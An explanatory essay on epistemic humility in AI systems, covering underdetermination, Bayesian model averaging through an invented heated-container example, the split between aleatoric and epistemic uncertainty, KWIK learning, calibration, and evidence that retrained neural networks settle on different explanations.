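# Epistemic humility in AI systems: representing uncertainty over competing explanations of data

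## Why do finite data leave several explanations standing, and what is lost by choosing one?

Epistemic humility in an AI system means that its predictions reflect how much its data leave undecided. AI systems learn from a finite number of cases, and people then use them on new ones. Usually, more than one explanation fits the original cases equally well. If those explanations predict different outcomes for a new case, a system that relies on only one can be both badly wrong and very confident. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Yoshua Bengio describes allowing every explanatory hypothesis that the data do not contradict as an "epistemically humble posture" that is central to the scientific method.

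Here, an explanation is any rule or model that assigns probabilities both to the data already observed and to cases not yet seen, such as a physical theory or a neural network with one particular setting of its parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which explanation is right, and more data could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains even when the right explanation is known. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair has only aleatoric uncertainty about the next roll. If they suspect that the die is loaded, they also have epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred rolls would remove most of it.

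### Underdetermination

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with a shopping bill. Someone spent ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. A book chapter, *Underdetermination in Science*, adds that the surviving explanations must conflict. For example, if the owner of a flat comes home to an open balcony door, forgetfulness and a strong wind are rival explanations. A theory stated in Celsius and the same theory stated in Fahrenheit would not count as rivals.

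The Greek philosopher Epicurus, in *Letter to Pythocles*, gave several explanations for nearly everything in the sky. The moon might wax and wane because it rotates, because of the shapes the air takes on, or because another body comes in between. He thought that people who accept one of these and reject another that fits the appearances equally well give up the study of nature and "tumble into myth". But as Tsouna points out in *The Method of Multiple Explanations Revisited*, he also thought that the basic truths of atomic physics have a single correct explanation, and in his surviving works he defends giving several explanations on the ground that it brings peace of mind.

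Later writers turned the practice into a principle, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states as "if more than one theory is consistent with the data, keep them all". The treatise then shows that this principle is not enough on its own. Someone who followed it strictly could not tell the time from a watch, since every time of day would remain equally possible whatever the dial showed. The principle also gives no way to choose between conflicting predictions from the remaining theories, so those theories need weights.

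The modern discussion goes back to the French physicist Pierre Duhem, writing in 1906, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, writing in 1951. Duhem argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with assumptions about instruments, conditions and much else. When a prediction fails, we therefore know that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. For example, when Uranus departed from the orbit predicted by Newton's mechanics, astronomers proposed an unknown planet and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory. Quine went further and argued that one could keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of the others.

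Duhem also saw the problem most relevant here, which can arise even when no prediction has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it contrastive underdetermination: any evidence that supports a theory may support other theories equally well. For example, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. Duhem concluded that an experiment that refutes one theory of light does not prove its competitor, because the physicist can never be sure of having thought of every possibility.

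Many philosophers are not troubled by the possibility of rival explanations. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that two theories with the same observable consequences may still differ in how well the evidence supports them, for instance because only one follows from a more general theory that has successes of its own. Philip Kitcher's response to the mere possibility of rivals was, roughly, to ask for an actual example. These are good replies to the claim that evidence never settles anything, but they help much less in a learning system's ordinary situation, where rivals are easy to write down and the evidence fails to distinguish them only because nobody has yet collected the case that would.

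That sort of underdetermination is transient, but some is permanent. No observation could determine whether Newton's universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Causal questions fall in between. If children who play violent video games are also more aggressive, the games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may like the games, or bullying may cause both. Bengio notes that even infinitely many such observations can fit several causal models if they do not cover all possible interventions. Statisticians call the set of causal graphs that fit the same distribution a Markov equivalence class, and narrowing it down requires intervening to change one of the variables.

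### Three explanations for the containers

In an invented example, a laboratory heats sealed containers and records which ones burst. So far, every smooth blue container has survived and every rough red one has burst. The laboratory has not tested any other combination of color and texture. It considers three explanations, each of which predicts the outcome correctly 95% of the time, to allow for occasional hidden flaws. The table gives the chance of bursting under each explanation.

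| Explanation | Weight | Blue smooth | Red rough | Blue rough | Red smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: colour decides (red bursts) | 0.5 | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| B: surface decides (rough bursts) | 0.4 | 5% | 95% | 95% | 5% |
| C: red or rough bursts | 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The weights are priors, the weights that the explanations have before anyone takes the data into account. C needs two conditions where A and B need one, which is a common reason for trusting an explanation less, but for the moment the numbers are simply given. Bayes' rule turns priors into posteriors, the weights after the data:

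$$P(H \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'} P(D \mid H')\,P(H')}$$

Here $H$ is an explanation, $D$ is the data and $P(H)$ is the prior. The likelihood, $P(D \mid H)$, is the probability of the data if $H$ is true. The sum in the denominator runs over all the explanations under consideration and makes the posterior weights add up to 1.

Suppose the record holds twenty containers. Explanation A gave each outcome a probability of 0.95, so its likelihood is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. B and C have the same likelihood. Multiplying the three priors by the same number and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives back the priors, so the posterior weights are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Two thousand more blue smooth and red rough containers would change nothing, whatever happened to them, because the three explanations make the same predictions for such containers. The size of a dataset is therefore not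 enough to justify confidence in one explanation.

### Choosing against averaging

Now a blue, rough container arrives. Explanation A has the largest weight, and anyone who uses only that explanation will estimate a 5% chance that the container bursts.

The alternative is to let every explanation make its prediction and average the predictions by weight. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$P(\text{burst}) = 0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.50$$

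From the same data and weights, choosing one explanation gives a 5% chance that the container bursts, while averaging over the explanations gives 50%. The 5% leaves out half of the weight, which is on explanations under which the container almost certainly bursts. If the weights are sound, meaning that the favoured explanation turns out right in about half of all situations like this one, then about half of such containers will burst, though anyone who relies on the favoured explanation alone will predict 5% each time.

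We can measure this loss by scoring the forecasts. A common rule gives a penalty of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The averaged forecast gets a penalty of 1 bit either way. The forecast from A alone gets 0.07 bits if the container survives and 4.3 bits if it bursts, an average of about 2.2 bits under the full set of weights.

Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues write in *Bayesian model averaging* (1999) that data analysts typically select one model and proceed as if it had generated the data, which leads to over-confident inferences and to decisions riskier than the analysts think. They propose averaging over the models instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues apply the argument to AI safety. If two explanations of the data are equally good and only one predicts that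 an action does harm, they want the system to estimate the probability of harm using both, because choosing either one would be arbitrary.

Choosing one explanation loses nothing where they all agree. All three explanations and their average give 5% for another blue smooth container, so testing a system on familiar cases will not show whether it holds one explanation or several. Choosing can also err on the side of pessimism. For a red smooth container, A alone gives 95%, while the average is 59%.

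### Splitting the uncertainty

The averaged forecast also has a defect. It gives blue rough containers a 50% chance of bursting, although none of the three explanations puts the chance anywhere near that. Here, the 50% means that either nearly all of these containers burst or nearly all survive, and nobody knows which. The same forecast would fit containers known to burst at random half the time. Further testing is very useful here because it can show which explanation is right, whereas it would only waste containers if bursting were known to be random.

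A calculation with entropy tells the two apart. For an event with probability $p$, entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

and it measures in bits how unpredictable the outcome is. It is 0 for a certainty and 1 for an even chance. The total uncertainty about the blue rough container is therefore $H(0.5) = 1$ bit. Next, suppose that somebody revealed the right explanation. Whichever it was, the chance of bursting would be either 5% or 95%, and in both cases the entropy would be about 0.29 bits. The weighted average of what would remain is therefore 0.29 bits, and that is the aleatoric part. The other 0.71 bits are epistemic. They equal the mutual information between explanation and outcome, that is, how much one would learn about the outcome, on average, by learning which explanation is right. If bursting were known to be a coin flip, the same calculation would give 1 bit aleatoric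 and nothing epistemic.

So a test is worthwhile. Suppose someone heats one blue rough container and it survives. The probability of this was 0.95 under A and 0.05 under both B and C. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.475, 0.02 and 0.005, and dividing these by their sum, 0.5, gives new weights of 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01. The averaged risk for the next blue rough container is now $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95$, or 9.5%. A second safe test lowers it to about 5.2%.

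| Safe tests so far | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chance of bursting | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| One | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 9.5% | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Two | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 5.2% | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |

(Differences of a hundredth are due to rounding.) The aleatoric part stays the same, and the risk cannot drop below 5% however many containers survive, because it is 5% even if A is true. After two tests, it makes little difference whether one chooses a single explanation or averages over them.

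If the first test container had burst, the weights of A, B and C would have become 0.05, 0.76 and 0.19, and the risk would have risen to 90.5%. The ratio of B to C would have stayed at four to one, because both make the same prediction for blue rough containers. Only a test of a red smooth container can distinguish them. How quickly the weights and the risk change depends on how reliably each explanation predicts the outcome. If each were right only 70% of the time, one safe test would lower the risk only from 50% to 42%.

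### Where the split misleads

Epistemic uncertainty is usually described as the part of a system's uncertainty that more data would reduce. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that this part has no definite size until one specifies how the system will gather new data. If a laboratory heats only blue smooth and red rough containers, its one bit of uncertainty about blue rough ones will never shrink, so the reducible part is zero. If it heats blue rough containers, the reducible part is 0.71 bits. Bickford Smith and colleagues propose replacing the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with an approach that starts from the decision at hand and its loss, which also determines how to measure uncertainty. If the loss is squared error, the right measure is variance, and the epistemic share for the containers is 81% instead of 71%.

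The line between the two parts also depends on what the system records. Suppose thin walls cause the 5% of exceptions. A system with no measurements of the walls has to treat those exceptions as chance, but with the measurements it can learn to account for them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) therefore describes the split as a modelling convention that depends on the class of models and the choice of features.

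*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) reports a stranger result. A completely ignorant learner might give equal weight to every possible chance of bursting from 0% to 100%. Its averaged forecast is again 50%, and its total uncertainty is again 1 bit. Yet the epistemic part is only about 0.28 bits, far less than the laboratory's 0.71 bits, even though the laboratory has narrowed the chance down to two values. A learner that was sure the chance is either exactly 0% or exactly 100% would score a full bit, so complete ignorance doesn't get the highest score. The score measures how much the right explanation would tell us about this one outcome, but it is a poor measure of how little the learner knows.

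The most worrying failure occurs when the true explanation is not on the list. Suppose the age of the seal determines whether a container bursts, and every blue smooth container so far has had a new seal. The next blue smooth container has an old one. A, B and C all give it a 5% chance of bursting, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty is zero, but the container bursts. As Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) write in *Position*, the split measures "disagreement among existing hypotheses, not ignorance about missing ones". They trained five neural networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and tested them on a mixture in which one image in five came from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The house numbers belonged to none of the ten categories, but the epistemic part of the uncertainty was not systematically higher for them than for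 the CIFAR-10 photographs. Duhem's physicist faces the same problem of never being sure that every hypothesis has been listed.

### Why ordinary training is content with one explanation

Nobody instructs a neural network to settle on a single explanation. The trouble is that the usual way of training gives it no reason to do anything else. Most systems learn by some form of maximum likelihood: training adjusts the parameters until the model gives the observed data as high a probability as it can. Take a learner that may put any weights it likes, $w_A$, $w_B$ and $w_C$, on the three container explanations. Its probability for each recorded outcome is

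$$0.95\,w_A + 0.95\,w_B + 0.95\,w_C = 0.95$$

whatever the weights are, as long as they add up to 1. All the weight on A gives the twenty-container record a likelihood of 0.36. So does all the weight on C, and so does the division 0.5, 0.4, 0.1. The training objective is flat across all these possibilities. This is the argument of Bengio and colleagues in miniature: as the standard objectives judge it, a learner is "just as well off" if it places all its belief in one explanation.

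The prior plays no part in that calculation, so a maximum-likelihood learner has no reason to prefer A. Of two learners with identical scores on the record, one could settle on A and forecast 5% for the blue rough container, while the other settles on B or C and forecasts 95%. The difference would come from something other than the evidence, which might be the random starting values of the parameters. Experiments would have to show whether real networks behave like this.

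Maximum-likelihood training does not favour a single explanation over a mixture that fits equally well, so a learner could in principle arrive at a sensible mixture. Bengio grants that any mixture of plausible hypotheses would fit the data as well as any one of them. But he argues that there may be exponentially many candidates, and that nothing in the objective favours the correct one or a mixture that contains it. In a neural network, the choice is also implicit in the parameters, and nobody knows how to read it off.

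A Bayesian objective removes the flatness. In one standard form, the learner chooses a set of weights $q$ over the explanations so as to minimise

$$\sum_H q(H)\log_2\frac{1}{P(D \mid H)} \;+\; \sum_H q(H)\log_2\frac{q(H)}{P(H)}$$

The left-hand sum measures how badly the explanations fit the data. For the containers it is the same for every choice of $q$, as before. The right-hand sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ departs from the prior. It is zero only for weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Putting all the weight on A gives a divergence of 1 bit, compared with 1.3 for B and 3.3 for C. In general, only the posterior minimises the objective, so a learner that trains well on it has to keep every explanation that retains appreciable weight. Bengio and colleagues compare the difference to one in reinforcement learning, where systems are trained by reward. A system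 that maximises reward can settle on any one good strategy, while one that matches its behaviour to the distribution of rewards has to look for all of them.

In the container example, though, those penalties and the 50% risk come entirely from the prior weights. If the laboratory had started with a weight of 0.9 on A, the same data and objective would have given a risk of 14%.

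## What would it mean for a learning system to know what it does not know?

The 50% risk for a blue rough container follows from the laboratory's records and prior weights, whether or not anybody calculates it. A learning system trained on the same records may contain nothing that corresponds to that figure. The records are inconclusive for every system trained on them, but this does not guarantee that a system will do any of three separate things: represent the uncertainty, for instance by keeping some weight on A, B and C; report it, by giving the figure of 50% or answering "I don't know"; or act on it, by asking for a test before anyone ships the container.

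Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, separates uncertainty in a system's information from uncertainty in the system itself. Someone's evidence may leave it open whether there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet, although that person is completely sure that there are. The mismatch can also run the other way, as when people doubt that they could learn Italian despite conclusive evidence that they could. For a machine, Rosa imagines product reviews that people have labelled as sincere or sarcastic. The labellers disagree about reviews containing "Thanks a lot", but a network trained on their labels may simply classify such a review as sincere. (Rosa calls uncertainty in the information "epistemic", which is not how machine-learning researchers use the word.)

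In Rosa's view, a state counts as uncertainty only if it has the effects of uncertainty, so storing the right number is not enough either. Suppose a network gives a claim a probability of 85%, but the program around it treats everything above 80% as true. Or a program computes a 96% chance that Quentin will make a new movie, then prints "Quentin will make a new movie" because its threshold for plain statements is 95%. Rosa prefers to say that these systems are not uncertain at all, rather than that they are uncertain and ignore it. Otherwise we would need a rule for when a system inherits the uncertainty of one of its parts, and it is hard to find one that also covers a program that has two networks and always uses the output of whichever is more certain.

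Rosa admits that this prevents us from criticising such a system for disregarding its own uncertainty. That seems a serious drawback for anyone who has to repair the system. If the network produces the 85%, changing the program around it may be enough, whereas a network that gives 100% from the start needs different training. Acting on an 85% chance is often sensible, but reasoning further from the rounded claim does damage. If the system rounds up four independent claims of 85% each, it treats their conjunction as certain, though the probability that all four are true is only 52%.

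A system can also represent uncertainty without probabilities. Rosa describes a pupil, Maria, who knows that there are eight planets but not what they are. When her teacher asks which is the largest, she is uncertain but has no candidate answers to divide her confidence among. A program could do something similar by storing a question it has failed to answer. The laboratory's program might store "Does anything besides colour and surface matter?" without listing any possible answers.

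A model can represent uncertainty about a question only if somebody raises it. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, argues that whatever a model leaves out does not widen its error bars. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, where the engineers' analysis gave too little weight to how the O-ring seals would behave at launch temperatures outside the range they had studied.

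### Humility without hedging

*Intellectual Humility* (Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues, 2015) defines the corresponding virtue in people as "proper attentiveness to, and owning of, one's intellectual limitations". Owning a limitation means believing one has it, admitting it to others, caring about it, and feeling regret rather than hostility when someone points it out. Representing one's ignorance correctly is not enough. In one of the paper's counterexamples, a man correctly believes that his opinions on current affairs are wholly unjustified, but fails to report this and still makes proclamations about politics and economics. In another, someone accepts that his most cherished beliefs leave out relevant evidence, but fails to act on this, drawing inferences from them as if they were knowledge.

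A rival account identifies humility with holding each belief as firmly as it deserves. Whitcomb and colleagues reply that this describes justified belief in general, although they expect humble people to be better at holding beliefs this way. For machines, the rival account has the advantage of being easy to state mathematically, since a belief deserves the confidence that the posterior gives it. Developers can also build in some of the behaviour that Whitcomb and colleagues describe, such as admitting ignorance, looking for more information and deferring to those who know better. The caring and regret that they also describe have no obvious counterpart in a forecasting system, and it is not clear that the system would be less reliable without them.

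Whitcomb and colleagues also reject the idea that humility means a low opinion of oneself. A humble person can judge their own strengths accurately, while a servile person notices little except their limitations. The mechanical equivalent of servility is a forecaster that answers 50% to every question. For a blue smooth container, all three explanations give a 5% risk, so this forecaster ignores what the laboratory knows. Its penalty is 1 bit per container, compared with an average of 0.29 bits for a forecast of 5%. It also never learns, and still answers 50% after two blue rough containers have survived, when the risk for the next one is 5.2%.

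A learning system should become more confident as it gains evidence, but only when that evidence bears on the question. Adding "I may be wrong" to every answer is no substitute, because users then cannot tell which answers to check.

### Calibration and base rates

The most familiar formal requirement is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

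Suppose the laboratory receives equal numbers of blue smooth and red rough containers, and about 5% of the blue smooth ones and 95% of the red rough ones burst. Half of all the containers then burst, so the forecaster that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster that answers 5% for blue smooth containers and 95% for red rough ones is also perfectly calibrated, but far more useful. Calibration does not measure this difference. In general, a system can be calibrated using only the base rate, which is how often the event happens overall.

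Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. A system that relies on explanation A alone is perfectly calibrated on the familiar containers, but calibration on those containers does not test its 5% forecast for a blue rough one.

### Answering correctly or not at all

A stricter requirement is that the learner either answer accurately or say "I don't know". *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a model of learning, called KWIK, on this idea. An adversary picks a rule from a class that the learner knows, then presents cases one at a time. For each case, the learner either predicts the value or says "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then observes the outcome. A single prediction that misses the right value by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must not exceed a chosen $\delta$. The model also limits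 how often the learner may say "I don't know", which rules out a learner that never makes a prediction.

In their opening example, an agent travels repeatedly between two points and wants to find the cheapest of three routes. Each stretch of a route has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them, but the agent does not know the weights. It starts with the middle route, which costs 13, and learns that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with features (1, 0, 0) costs 1. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit these observations perfectly. They also imply that the other two routes cost 14 each, so an agent that adopts them will take the middle route forever.

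A KWIK learner instead works out which costs the observations determine. A stretch with features (0, 1, 1) must cost 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are, so the bottom route must cost 14. But the observations do not determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), and the top route contains such stretches. The agent therefore tries the top route and finds that it costs only 12.

If there are finitely many possible explanations and chance plays no part in the outcomes, the learner can keep every explanation that fits the data so far, answer when they all agree, and otherwise say "I don't know". The outcome observed after each "I don't know" rules out at least one explanation, so a learner that starts with $N$ explanations says "I don't know" at most $N-1$ times.

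Suppose the containers had no hidden flaws, so that A, B and C each predicted every outcome with certainty. The learner could answer immediately for blue smooth and red rough containers, but would say "I don't know" about the first blue rough one. If that container survived, only A would remain, and the learner could answer every later question. If it burst, B and C would remain, and the learner would say "I don't know" once more, about the first red smooth container.

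The weights have no role in this procedure. An explanation with a weight of 0.001 prevents an answer just as effectively as one with a weight of 0.5. Chance makes matters worse. Suppose a learner treats blue rough containers like a coin of unknown bias and has to estimate their risk to within 5 percentage points, with a 5% probability of failure. The bound that Li and colleagues use is

$$T \geq \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

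which comes to 738 containers, and the learner says "I don't know" to all of them.

For some simple classes the number is far larger. Suppose a container bursts only if it has one particular combination of twenty yes-or-no features. A learner that guesses "survives" whenever it is unsure will make at most 21 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" more than a million times, because in the worst case it has to try nearly all $2^{20}$ combinations. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls the demand for complete certainty "excessively strong" for this reason. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK as setting an infinite penalty for a mistake and a finite penalty for abstaining, which fits few real decisions.

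KWIK also assumes that the true rule is in the class. If safety depends on the age of the seal, A, B and C will all agree that a blue smooth container with an old seal is safe, so the learner will give a wrong answer. Li and colleagues left this case as an open problem. In *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011), Szita and Szepesvári relaxed the assumption by allowing some error in the best available rule, but found that learning could then be substantially slower even in simple problems.

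### Confidence that the posterior does not share

A third requirement compares the system with an ideal reasoner. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose it for Scientist AI, a design for a system that predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Let $Q$ be the probability that the trained system gives to a statement, and $P_n$ the probability from the exact Bayesian posterior. For a chosen level $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the system fails on a question if

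$$Q < \tfrac{\rho}{2} \text{ and } P_n > \rho, \quad\text{or}\quad Q > 1-\tfrac{\rho}{2} \text{ and } P_n < 1-\rho$$

At $\rho = 0.2$, the system fails on a question if it gives a probability below 10% where the posterior gives more than 20%, or above 90% where the posterior gives less than 80%. It is ρ-epistemically cautious if the share of questions on which it fails goes to zero as training continues. The table shows the results of this test at $\rho = 0.2$ for several possible forecasts for the containers.

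| Container | Forecast | Posterior | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue rough, no tests yet | 5% | 50% | Fails |
| Blue rough, no tests yet | 12% | 50% | Passes |
| Blue rough, after one safe test | 5% | 9.5% | Passes |
| Red smooth, no tests yet | 95% | 59% | Fails |
| Blue smooth | 50% | 5% | Passes |

A system that relies on A alone rightly fails on the untested blue rough container. After one safe test, the same 5% is acceptable because the evidence now nearly supports it. But the second row shows that a forecast can be far from the posterior and still pass, as long as it isn't extreme. The forecaster in the last row always answers 50% and never fails at any level. Bengio and colleagues therefore call a predictor accurate only if it is cautious and also approaches the posterior.

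They prove that their predictor becomes cautious with enough training, assuming that it converges to the posterior. Any failure requires the forecast and the posterior to differ by more than $\rho/2$, which is 10 percentage points at $\rho = 0.2$. Convergence here means that gaps this large become vanishingly rare among the questions the predictor receives in use, so failures must become vanishingly rare too. The result depends almost entirely on this assumption. Only the posterior minimises the training objective, but a real network may stop well short of the minimum, and for most problems of interest nobody can compute the exact posterior to check.

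The guarantee also holds only on average over questions. If one question in ten thousand concerns a blue rough container, a system could be overconfident about every such container and still fail on only 0.01% of its questions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that rare cases of overconfidence may remain after any finite amount of training, and suggest extra margins where safety is at stake.

A forecast that matches the posterior perfectly is still no better than the posterior. If the prior weight on A is 0.9, the posterior risk for a blue rough container is 14%, so a forecast of 5% would pass at $\rho = 0.2$. For the blue smooth container with the old seal, the posterior risk is itself 5%.

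### What developers ask of their models

Some developers have adopted norms of this kind. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a long description of the values and behaviour it intends them to have. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that the constitution's standard of honesty includes calibration as well as truthfulness and transparency. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the constitution, also reject help given in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". They warn that Claude's behaviour may not always meet these ideals.

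OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls its formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline and "Do not lie" as a user-level rule.

These norms mainly concern how a model reports uncertainty. A model could follow the instruction to express uncertainty by learning which questions people usually answer cautiously, without representing any rival explanations. Calibration is a stricter requirement, because the model's stated confidence must match how often it is right, but a model can meet that requirement too by knowing base rates.

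*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research, argues that AI systems that produce and curate knowledge should show competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous behaviors". *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, counts low epistemic humility among the existing failures of alignment.

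The most concrete example is AVA, a research assistant for people who work on public policy and economic development. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team mostly from the World Bank based it on "Humble AI", the idea that designers should be sceptical of confident claims, curious about what is unknown, and committed to not distrusting people who deserve trust. AVA searches more than 4,000 World Bank reports and links its claims to particular pages. If the reports do not support an answer, it responds "I don't know", explains why and suggests other ways to ask.

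More than 2,200 people in 116 countries took part in a five-month trial. In interviews, users said that the refusals helped them see what AVA could and could not cover. Sustained use was associated with savings of 2.4 to 3.9 hours a week, by users' own estimates. The trial is good evidence that people will accept a system that sometimes answers "I don't know". But whether AVA gives that answer depends on what its library supports. If every report in the library favoured one explanation because nobody had tested the others, AVA could still give a confident answer with a page reference for every claim.

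## Do trained neural networks settle on one explanation where several fit?

Researchers often test whether real networks commit to one explanation by training the same network many times on the same data and changing only the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the order of the training examples. If chance decides which explanation each copy learns, the copies will score equally well on familiar cases but give different answers on new ones.

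### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Those predictors may behave very differently on data from other sources. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they found such differences in image recognition, medicine and language processing.

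One of the simplest examples from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate of $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$, so the early data determine only that difference. If the rate is 0.2 per day, for instance, $\beta$ could be 0.3 with $D$ at 10 days, or 0.7 with $D$ at 2 days. Both pairs fit the early data, but about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 5% with the second. When they fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ from which the fitting started.

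For images, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on distorted ones, and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions. They also tested 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which all started from the same network, pretrained on 300 million other images. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between copies in percentage points.

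| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones, and a copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. This variation was still small compared with the drop from 76% to 20% that all the copies shared. Chance in training explains the differences between copies on pixelated photographs, but not the shared drop.

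D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They plotted calibration curves for two copies, which were nearly identical for the four camera types in the training data but clearly different for the new one. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, but the copies' scores varied more than sampling error would easily explain.

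In a language experiment, the researchers made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, and had them work out which person a pronoun referred to. Every version was between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but the correlation between a version's gender associations for professions and the actual share of women in those professions ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. More accurate versions were not noticeably more or less stereotyped, so the task did not require the stereotypes.

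### How often the answer depends on the model

The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of a reference model's. It is named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of a crime. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) notes that such models may make the same predictions for different reasons. Predictive multiplicity means that their predictions conflict. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses the term ambiguity for one measure of this, the share of cases that receive conflicting predictions from models in the set. If A, B and C make up the set, the ambiguity is zero for blue smooth and red rough containers and 100% for the other two kinds.

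A simpler measure is how often two models disagree. Two networks that are each wrong about 24% of the time could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 48% of the photographs. The ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, so retraining the network would change its answer for roughly one photograph in six. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51%, although in many of those cases both answers were wrong.

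This matters when the cases are people, even if accuracy stays the same. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) gives the example of a model that denies someone a loan that an equally accurate model would approve. It also cites evidence that predictions vary most for people near the line between approval and refusal, and that the variation disproportionately affects minority groups. It is usually impossible to list every model in a Rashomon set, but a sample may be enough. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small collection of models could closely approximate the ambiguity across a set of about two million if they were varied enough.

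### Simplicity bias

Retraining a network several times reveals alternative explanations only if some of the runs learn them. Training strongly favours explanations that are easy to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of vehicles. Every image in one class combined a zero with a car, and every image in the other combined a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, the trained networks did no better than chance. When the vehicles were shuffled instead, they did as well as before. The networks had learned to use only the digits. On artificial data, networks relied on the simplest cue even when it could give at most 95% accuracy and more complex cues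 could give 100%.

Averaging several separately trained networks did not remove the bias. If colour is much easier to learn than surface texture, a hundred networks trained on the laboratory's records may all learn explanation A and give a blue rough container a 5% risk. They would agree because of how networks learn, since the records favour neither colour nor texture. Agreement between networks is therefore poor evidence that the data support only one explanation, though disagreement is still good evidence that several fit.

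Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will give up an easy cue. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the data. A rule costs $L$ bits to describe, plus $d$ extra bits for every example because its predictions are imperfect. With $N$ examples the total is $L + Nd$, so a complex rule beats a simple one when

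$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{d_{\text{simple}} - d_{\text{complex}}}$$

For example, if the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch should come at 10,000 examples.

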